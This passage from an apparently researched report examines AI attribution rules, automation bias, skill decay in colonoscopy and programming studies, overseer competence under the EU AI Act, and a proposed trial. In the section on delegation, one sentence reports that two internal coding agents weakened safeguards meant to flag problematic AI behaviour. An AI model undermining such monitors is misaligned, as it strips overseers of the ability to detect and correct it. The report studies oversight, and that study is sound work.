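A participant who first forecasts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 200 and settles on 150 has given the AI's forecast a weight of 0.5. A lower weight does not necessarily mean better checking, since the AI may have been right. Dharanikota and Ilango will therefore also measure forecast errors, which will be more useful to anyone writing a rule.

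A supervisor's opinion can also influence people who have to justify their judgments. Participants in *Check the box!* and in Malin and colleagues' study had no particular boss to please, but employees usually do. *The social context of accountability* describes an experiment in which 191 people rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected to justify their ratings or to earn a reward for accuracy, and some heard that a supervisor had already rated the interviewer poorly. Accountable participants who knew the supervisor's opinion gave harsher and less accurate ratings. If a manager says that the AI's draft looks excellent and then asks an employee to justify any changes, the employee may agree instead of checking. Lerner and Tetlock's review likewise found that accountability works best when people don't know what their audience thinks.

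### Rewriting "I take full responsibility"

Many AI policies ask for a sentence such as this one:

> I used AI to prepare this patch and take full responsibility for its contents.

The sentence may be useful in a dispute, but an author could truthfully sign it without having opened the file. A more useful statement would say what the author did (the details here are invented):

> I read every changed line. I wrote one test myself, which fails on the old code and passes on the new. According to the AI output, the lock in the read function was unnecessary. I checked the functions that call the read function, found one that needs the lock, and kept it. I also looked for other uses of the same buffer, which the AI output had not covered, and found none. I have not tested the patch on a machine with more than eight processors.

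The sentence about the lock describes a check for commission errors, because the author compared the AI's advice with other evidence. The search for other uses of the buffer checks for omission errors. A rule should cover both checks. If a form's only question is "Did you verify the AI's output?", people can answer yes after checking only what the AI mentioned. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so people probably need a specific instruction to look for what the AI left out.

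The last sentence is there because a reviewer needs to know what remains unchecked. It also makes the statement easier to write honestly, since the author doesn't have to pretend the checks were complete.

The same approach works in other jobs. A recruiter could write, "I opened all ten applications and compared each one with the essential requirements before looking at the AI's ranking." A lawyer could write, "I found each of the 14 cited cases in a legal database and read the passages we rely on." These checks address mistakes that AI tools are known to make. Forms should name such mistakes next to the question, since warnings about specific errors have worked better in these experiments than appeals to duty.

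Long forms take time, and people who fill in the same one every day will start copying yesterday's answers. A project can ask for two or three checks that matter for the type of work, then ask a few randomly chosen contributors to demonstrate one of them. They might rerun the test or explain why the lock has to stay. Contributors should know about these spot checks before they start, because a surprise check can't affect finished work.

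When the airline pilots described how they had made their decisions, they often remembered seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. An author could likewise sincerely report a routine check that never took place, so it helps to record each check at the time and, where possible, attach something it produced, such as a test result.

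## Whether attribution protects human skill

Some supporters of attribution rules hope that crediting AI will protect people's unaided skill. Whether it can depends partly on what threatens that skill.

An expert who uses AI can stop practising and get worse. A novice can rely on AI from the start and never learn, a problem known as "never-skilling", according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. Deskilling covers both, but researchers have to compare the expert with the same expert earlier, and the novice with other novices who learned without AI. Even without deskilling, people can believe they have a skill they lack, for example when someone who was never good at logic gets good answers from a chatbot and takes them as a sign of talent.

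The main studies of these problems tested AI use without any attribution rule or AI label. They show how serious each problem is, and the case for attribution has to start from that evidence.

### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

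*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The tool was active on only some dates, so the same doctors regularly worked without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

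Every centre started using AI within the same few weeks, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the extra workload may have affected the results. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Even adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the centres started using AI. But the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. *Augmentation or erosion?*,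 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% before the tool arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Across 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Either the Polish doctors' skills had declined too much for the tool to make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload lowered detection both with and without the tool.

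Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such a tool become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was also looking for growths. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, propose a more benign explanation they call *skill reallocation*, in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study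 as hypothesis-generating.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (any growth, adenoma or not) of 5 millimetres or more.

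| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher odds. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that means a final rate between roughly 23% and 31%, so a drop of five points is still possible. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study in the last period than in the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some harm from the AI.

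Pedersen and colleagues think the two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, unaided performance may dip while people use a tool routinely and recover once they stop. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool arrived. The evidence for a permanent loss of skill is therefore weak. A temporary dip would still matter to a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would perform less well without AI if the system failed.

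### Better results with AI, unknown skill without it

A trial can show that AI improves people's work without measuring their skill. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and they raised no more false alarms. This is strong evidence about assisted performance, but the trial did not test how well radiologists who had grown used to the AI could read mammograms alone.

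Comparing work with and without AI over the same period can make a decline look like an improvement. After doctors in Poland began using the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of about three percentage points. But the rate before they began using it was 28.4%, about three points higher than the later rate with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier colonoscopy trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were also getting used to the tool.

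### Novices who never learn

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly given some novices access to AI and then tested everyone without it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model with prompts designed to protect learning, and a third group had no AI.

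According to the working paper's abstract, quoted in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, GPT Base improved students' performance by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127% while they had access. Once the researchers took access away, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that GPT Base was helping. The experiment covered about 15% of the year's curriculum, so it is better evidence about learning particular topics than about becoming good at mathematics.

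Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults who already knew how to program. They recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional software developers, to learn Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks. All had written instructions and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

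The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a standardised difference of 0.74 (*p* = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, but the gap was probably slightly smaller, since 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill most useful to someone who has to check AI-written code. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

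Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing those required understanding the concepts that the quiz tested.

The experiment covered an hour with one library, and the quiz came immediately afterwards, so the results may not hold over a career. The participants also had less reason to learn Trio than programmers who need it for their jobs. On the other hand, the assistant was an old-fashioned chatbot that answered questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from coding agents, which need much less input from the user. They also discuss two studies with similar results, in which AI improved people's writing or data analysis but the improvement disappeared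 when they worked without it. The people in those studies failed to gain a skill from using AI, which is less serious than losing one.

### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Participants in the programming study varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How participants used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
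|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

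People who asked for explanations scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. Those who asked only about concepts were also faster than everyone except the people who delegated everything, so protecting their learning took very little extra time.

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how they worked. Curious or capable programmers may be more likely to ask why something works, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. The table is a good source of ideas to test, but it doesn't show that telling a delegator to ask for explanations would raise his score to 65%.

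Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence that how people use AI matters, because they assigned the tools to students at random. Their abstract reports the 17% loss for GPT Base, and the paper's title puts the harm down to the lack of guardrails. An organisation could likewise configure its assistant to protect learning, without relying on each employee's self-discipline.

Teachers often recommend attempting a task before asking the AI, but the evidence for this advice is indirect. The seven programmers who asked only about concepts came close to following it, since they wrote the code and dealt with the errors themselves. But a first attempt doesn't guarantee careful thought afterwards. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), students had to commit to an answer before consulting ChatGPT, and those who consulted it freely still accepted 62.4%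 of its wrong recommendations.

Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores. Banning copying and pasting would therefore probably slow people down without teaching them anything more.

### People who misjudge their skill

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can judge their own performance when using AI. In the first study, 246 Americans answered 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. The second study added a group without AI and offered everyone a bonus for accurate estimates.

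| | Actual score out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, first study | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| With AI, second study | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI, second study | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised people's scores, but people overestimated their scores by nearly four points whether or not they used it. The second study therefore suggests that people are already overconfident and that AI doesn't correct this. It doesn't support the popular view that AI makes people overconfident.

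The estimates in the table also concern assisted performance, and someone can overrate their work with ChatGPT while being realistic about what they could do without it. In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many problems they would have solved alone, and the average answer was 11.6. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked alone had averaged 9.5, so the AI users were probably about two points too optimistic. Yet people in the second study who had just worked without AI estimated their scores at 13.6. By that comparison, using ChatGPT seems to have made people more modest about their unaided ability, although a guess about a hypothetical test differs from an estimate of a test just taken.

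The programmers in the Trio study who used AI also had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and some participants said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. AI may give people a false belief in their own skill, but the evidence for this is the weakest of the three bodies of evidence here.

### Whether crediting the tool corrects self-assessment

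An attribution rule might protect skill by making people face how much the AI did. A programmer who has to write "the AI designed and wrote this" may realise that she couldn't have done the work herself, and decide to practise.

Ren's experiment supports the first part of this account. The 342 students, all at one Chinese university, answered reasoning questions alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT plus a brief reflection prompt before their final answer. The prompt made students' reports of how much they had relied on the AI more accurate, raising their score on Ren's index of awareness from 0.41 to 0.59. It also weakened their tendency to take credit for right answers and blame something else for wrong ones. An attribution form that asks what the AI contributed could plausibly have a similar effect. But Ren did not test a requirement to disclose AI use to readers, and people who expect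 a penalty for admitting reliance may reflect less honestly.

A record is also only as accurate as its author's memory, and people often remember an AI's idea as their own. Even a perfect record would show only how much the programmer had relied on the AI, not how well she would do without it. Two people might both let an AI write a sorting function, one because she has written fifty of them and the other because he doesn't know how. Their records would be the same, so both would have to try working alone to find out what they can do.

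Knowing about a gap in one's understanding also does not close it. The programmers who admitted to such gaps did so after the task, when the chance to learn from it had passed. Another reason for caution is that people in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated their scores even when they expected a reward for accuracy. In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more.

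### Whether it prompts reflection in time

Reflection can help more if it happens during the work. Fernandes argues for this in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, calling for platforms that "encourage our reflection process". In Ren's experiment, the prompt cut how often students accepted wrong advice from 62.4% to 39.7%. It appeared after they had consulted ChatGPT but before they gave their final answer, so they could still change their minds. Most attribution forms are submitted with the finished work, when it is too late to do so.

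Ren's result is about judgement on the task at hand, and Ren explicitly does not extend it to long-term learning. Someone can get better at rejecting bad advice without learning to do good work unaided.

It also matters what people have to disclose. If participants in the Trio study had simply labelled their code "AI-assisted", the label would have been the same for those who scored 24% and those who scored 86%. Disclosing how much of the code the AI wrote would not have reliably separated them either. The two participants with the highest average let the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood. The four who scored worst wrote or edited code and kept asking the AI to check it. It would be more useful to have people record what they tried before consulting the AI and what they can now explain. Those behaviours went with learning in this study, though nobody has shown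 that requiring such a record produces them.

A person could also comply fully with an attribution rule and learn nothing. "The AI wrote all of this and I pasted it in" is an honest, complete attribution, but that pattern of use ended in a score of 39%. A bare label may even encourage such delegation if people expect no recognition for doing more themselves.

### Whether it shows managers who lacks practice

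Managers used to learn much about employees' skills by looking at their work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI breaks this connection, because a novice can use it to produce work that looks like an expert's, while part of the competence remains in the system. Its argument is mainly theoretical, but the results for the Turkish students fit it well, since those with GPT Base did better than their classmates during practice and worse when working alone. If managers can no longer judge skill from finished work, they might at least use a record of AI use to identify whose skills to worry about.

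Heavy AI use would be a crude guide to whether someone's skill is fading. All 13 Norwegian doctors worked with the same tool, yet some improved and others declined. A manager who relied on this sign would misjudge many people, and employees who expected that would have another reason to hide their AI use. The manager could also read too much into the difference between someone's results with and without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the paper does not attribute the gap to AI.

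Records of AI use are more useful for measuring an organisation's performance with and without AI separately. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit the two as separate indicators, which requires knowing which examinations involved AI. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a drop in doctors' unassisted detection rate only because they could tell the two kinds of examination apart. If they had pooled every colonoscopy after the tool arrived, they would have found a detection rate of about 24%, without knowing how well the doctors performed alone.

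For this purpose, an accurate yes-or-no record of whether AI was used on each piece of work is enough. Software can often record this automatically if people use the organisation's own tools. But some work has to be done without AI, and the people doing it should not choose which work that is. A programmer who turns the assistant off only for easy patches will look highly skilled without it. The Polish centres avoided this problem by using the date to determine whether AI was used.

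An organisation also has to make sure that people don't use AI for work they are supposed to do unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so in the next run, despite clearer warnings. The researchers got reliable results only after moving to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. An employee whose job might depend on the result would have a stronger motive to cheat than these paid volunteers, who had only a fee at stake.

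### The missing experiment

None of the studies cited here varied an attribution rule and later tested people's unaided skill. Experiments on labels and anticipated disclosure end when participants hand in their work or somebody rates it. Experiments on learning go on to test participants without AI, but did not require them to credit it. Ren comes closest, by changing how people reflect on their reliance, but measured their answers to the same questions rather than what they could later do alone.

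The claim that attribution protects skill therefore depends on combining these results, and the weakest step is the inference that people who know they relied on AI will do more of the work themselves. The programmers who noticed their gaps had no second task on which to act differently. Employees would have that chance, but they also work to deadlines, and a rule that only requires them to credit the AI gives them no extra time to practise.

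## Keeping overseers competent and testing the rule

An organisation that wants competent overseers first has to decide which skills are worth keeping. It then has to schedule time for overseers to work without AI, and it can use assistance records to help decide who needs that time most.

### What an overseer must be able to do unaided

An overseer doesn't have to match the AI at everything. A maintainer can review Torvalds's file-reading patches well without being able to write them in an afternoon. But she has to work out for herself where two operations might collide, without relying on the AI's tests. She also has to recognise when a failed test outweighs the AI's explanation of why the code is fine. If she decides to stop the work, she needs to know how to undo it and who can carry on without the AI.

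The list changes as tools improve. For instance, nobody has to recheck a machine-checked proof line by line, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians think it means. An organisation can draw up its own list by reviewing past failures and asking what a person would have had to notice, without a hint from an AI, to catch each one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

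The EU's AI Act splits the duty of oversight between *providers*, who develop a high-risk AI system, and *deployers*, who use it in their work. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

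Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the duty to enable awareness of this bias should fall on the provider, because people over-rely on a system in the deployer's offices, partly for reasons the provider doesn't control, such as users' motivation and how the organisation runs. Awareness may also achieve little. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, participants who read a warning about AI errors did some extra checking but did not choose better applicants.

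Laux and Ruschemeier point out that over-reliance is also hard to prove, because a regulator would often need to know the right decision. A deployer can avoid this problem by testing overseers on cases with known answers. But neither article specifies how often overseers should work without the AI or how to test them. While the law was being prepared, the European Parliament warned that people who depend on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The Act's final recitals, which explain its purpose, omit that warning.

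Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems without changing the text of either article:

| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

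Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation softened a separate duty in Article 4, which required employers to ensure that their staff understood AI. Employers now have to take measures to support that understanding.

The Act relies on technical standards to fill in the details, and most of these are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. So for now, deployers have to decide for themselves what a competent overseer can do.

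### More delegation, less practice

Overseers get less practice as they hand over more work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
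|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as OpenAI acknowledged.

Suppose a researcher delegates ten of the shorter tasks each week and takes over any that an agent can't finish. At the March rate she would take over about eight, and at the October rate about five. If agents finished 90% of them, she would take over one a week, after doing very little of that kind of work herself for months.

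She would also have less time to review each agent's work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day on supervision could therefore give each hour of agent work about ten and a half minutes.

The agents' success rate also varied by task. From August to mid-October, it was 25% for code that serves models to users and 79% for monitoring training runs for problems. Monitoring is a form of oversight, so people who delegate it may lose practice at noticing when something is wrong. They can't always rely on automated monitors instead. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

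In the first half of the year, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Researchers OpenAI interviewed later in the year still criticised the agents' research judgement.

More output also means more to check. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as The Rundown AI reports.

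Other organisations are delegating more too. The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of its own AI research led by its Claude models rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August. A model leads when it does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The share of individual users who had asked it to do at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

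### Finding out who lacks practice

An organisation can begin by using assistance records to count how many pieces of work each overseer did or checked without AI in the past three months. Counting each type of task separately matters because a reviewer might have checked 20 patches unaided in that time without once having to look for a race condition.

Airlines already use a simple count of this kind. US rules require their pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But a count is only useful if it covers the right skill. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

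Nobody has tested whether assistance records reliably identify overseers who need practice. Heavy AI use is only a crude guide to fading skill, so the counts in those records should be a basis for choosing who practises next, while competence should be judged with a test.

### Scheduling work without the AI

In January 2013 the FAA warned that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand. It encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

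A small study suggests that overseers should practise the thinking that automation usually does for them. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study had no earlier test to compare with, so some of the pilots may never have been good at these tasks.

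If the same is true of people who oversee AI, a programmer who occasionally writes code without an assistant would be practising the wrong skill. She should also practise deciding which parts of an unfamiliar patch are risky and using failed tests to work out what went wrong.

The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on how much unaided work doctors need to keep their skills. If the AI tool caused the Polish doctors' decline, regular days without it did not prevent that decline. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether and showed no lasting loss. Longer stretches without AI may therefore work better than scattered days, but the two studies differed in too many ways for us to be sure.

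Managers should choose the cases that overseers handle without AI by date or at random. Where working without AI would put someone at risk, overseers can practise on finished cases with known outcomes.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Overseers can also get some practice during ordinary AI-assisted work. The software saves the AI's answer and shows it only after the overseer has entered her own. For a long patch, her first answer could be a short list of the places where she expects problems.

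In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an employer who uses them can expect complaints.

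Committing to an answer first does not always help. Ren's students did this, and those who then consulted ChatGPT freely still accepted most of its wrong recommendations. A more reliable benefit is that first answers measure the overseer's unaided skill. Comparing them with the final answers also shows whether the overseer abandoned a correct judgement or corrected a wrong one. Doing this for every case would be slow, but doing it for a random one in ten would build a useful record over a year.

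### Testing with known faults and retraining

The organisation often can't check first answers on ordinary work because it doesn't know the right answer, but it can add cases where it does. Airports have long done this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught one.

A test for people who oversee AI should include faults that the AI failed to mention and faults that it recommended introducing, because people can be good at catching one kind and poor at the other. It should also include work without faults, to measure false alarms.

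A single short test gives only a rough estimate of one person's skill. An overseer who finds 12 of 20 faults scores 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 81%. If the overseer finds 60 of 100 faults over a year, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%. Small tests can show which types of fault a whole team misses, but they are too imprecise to rank its members.

Overseers also have to agree to the testing beforehand, and someone has to remove every planted fault before the work goes into use. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty patches to the Linux kernel's maintainers without warning them, to see whether they would notice. In 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the maintainers, banned the university from contributing.

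People's training should depend on their results. Teaching people about typical errors may help those who follow wrong advice, as it did in Skitka's experiment. That training did not reduce omission errors, so people who miss what the AI leaves out may instead need practice searching without its list of findings. People should also see their mistakes soon after making them. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they got immediate feedback along with a bonus. A later test with new cases can show whether the training worked.

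### How the procedure fails

The assistance records that start the procedure will be accurate only if people feel safe filling them in. If a manager uses them to mark down heavy AI users, people will leave things out, and those who most need practice will appear to have had plenty. So the records should go to whoever schedules practice, not to whoever sets pay. This protection can't be complete, because an organisation has to take people off oversight duty if they repeatedly miss serious faults, and everyone will know that. But it can base that decision on tests, which are harder to falsify than the records.

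Tests fail when overseers recognise them, perhaps because the planted faults look artificial or always arrive on the same day of the week. Overseers then search hard on the test and skim the rest of their work. An overseer who does well on a test full of faults may also do much worse in a job where faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, as a stand-in for baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A better test uses real faults from the organisation's past, spread thinly through ordinary work.

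Practice can also be too easy. The FAA sensibly suggested hand-flying when the workload was low, because a pilot who is out of practice shouldn't attempt a difficult landing with passengers on board. But easy flights don't prepare a pilot for a failed instrument in a storm. Airlines use simulators for that, and other organisations need an equivalent, such as having overseers work through old incidents from the beginning without knowing how they ended.

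The least obvious failure is in choosing which AI outputs people review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She tested eight reasonable set-ups, varying, for example, whether the prompt included examples or the model explained its reasoning. All eight were 68% to 70% accurate when compared with topics assigned by human coders.

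Yorke then applied a common type of rule, under which a human reviews any output whose confidence score is below a threshold. With the same threshold, the rule would have sent 0.9% of outputs to a reviewer under one set-up and 41.0% under another. This was partly because the software in some set-ups took the score from a point before the model had given its final answer. But an organisation using the first set-up could easily believe that it had very little to check.

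Sending people only the disputed cases causes a different problem. The eight set-ups agreed with one another on about 908 questions. For 191 of these, or 21%, they all gave the same label and the human coders had given a different one. Reviewers who saw only disagreements between set-ups would never see any of these 191. Leaving the disputed questions out of the evaluation would also have raised the main set-up's reported accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing a single answer. (The human coders may have been wrong about some of the 191, but nobody would find that out either without looking.)

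Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of unflagged outputs. If 5% of those outputs are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output. An overseer still has to notice the fault, which is another reason to include unflagged cases in her practice.

### A trial of the rule

Each of these steps has some evidence behind it, but nobody has shown that requiring people to credit AI improves their work or protects their skill. A trial could compare three groups of programmers who all use the same AI tool for twelve weeks. The first group would have no attribution rule, the second would add a bare label to AI-assisted patches, and the third would write a short assistance record of what the AI did, what the author checked and what remains untested.

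Everyone learns their group's rule before starting. Participants in every group agree to let the trial's software log all their AI use, so the researchers can see who leaves out a label or writes a false record.

Each week, participants write one patch with the AI and review about seven others. All three groups review the same patches, which come from programmers who worked with AI before the trial and wrote real assistance records at the time. Over the twelve weeks, each reviewer sees 20 patches with a known fault and 60 without one. The no-rule group sees only the code, while the other two groups also see the label or the record. The researchers should use faults that were discovered only after the author wrote the record. If they planted the faults and then wrote the records themselves, they might unintentionally give the reviewers hints.

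| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Effort | Minutes spent on each patch, changes made to the AI's code and tests run |
| Faults found | Share of the 20 faulty patches in which the reviewer identifies the fault |
| False alarms | Share of the 60 sound patches that the reviewer wrongly reports as faulty |
| Felt responsibility | Separate ratings for oneself and the AI, given before learning whether the work was sound |
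| Later unaided skill | Tests without AI before the trial, at the end and three months later |

Reviewers have to say where the fault is, so that rejecting a faulty patch for the wrong reason doesn't count as finding the fault. Each skill test needs new cases, and someone has to supervise it to stop people from using AI.

This design shows what happens when reviewers get accurate labels and records, but in a real project many authors would leave them out. A second version could attach labels only as often as authors in the trial added them, which would test the rule as people actually follow it.

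The organisers should also schedule the same unaided practice for all three groups. If only the people who write records get it, any gain in skill could come from the practice alone. Alternatively, the organisers could schedule practice for half of each group. That would show whether practice helps overall, but finding out whether it helps more when people keep records would take a much larger trial.

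### Separating the rule from the AI

Because everyone in the three groups uses AI, comparing them can show whether a rule slows the loss of skill but not how much skill people lose by using AI. That requires a fourth group that works without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give precise definitions for this purpose. They compare average results at the same moment for people with different histories:

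- The *immediate effect* is the result of people using the AI for the first time, minus the result of people who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* is the result of people who have had the AI all along, minus the result of people using it for the first time.
- The *skilling effect* is the result of people who had the AI until now and have just lost it, minus the result of people who have never had it.

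The immediate and habituation effects add up to the *global effect*, the difference between always having the AI and never having it.

The hypothetical reviewer from the start of this reference shows how these effects differ. After two years with her tool, she finds 93 of 100 faults with it and 30 without it. Suppose an equally able colleague who has never used AI finds 60 alone and would find 96 on first getting the tool. The immediate effect is then +36 faults (96 − 60), the habituation effect −3 (93 − 96), the global effect +33 (93 − 60) and the skilling effect −30 (30 − 60). An ordinary trial would show the global gain but not the drop in how many faults she finds alone.

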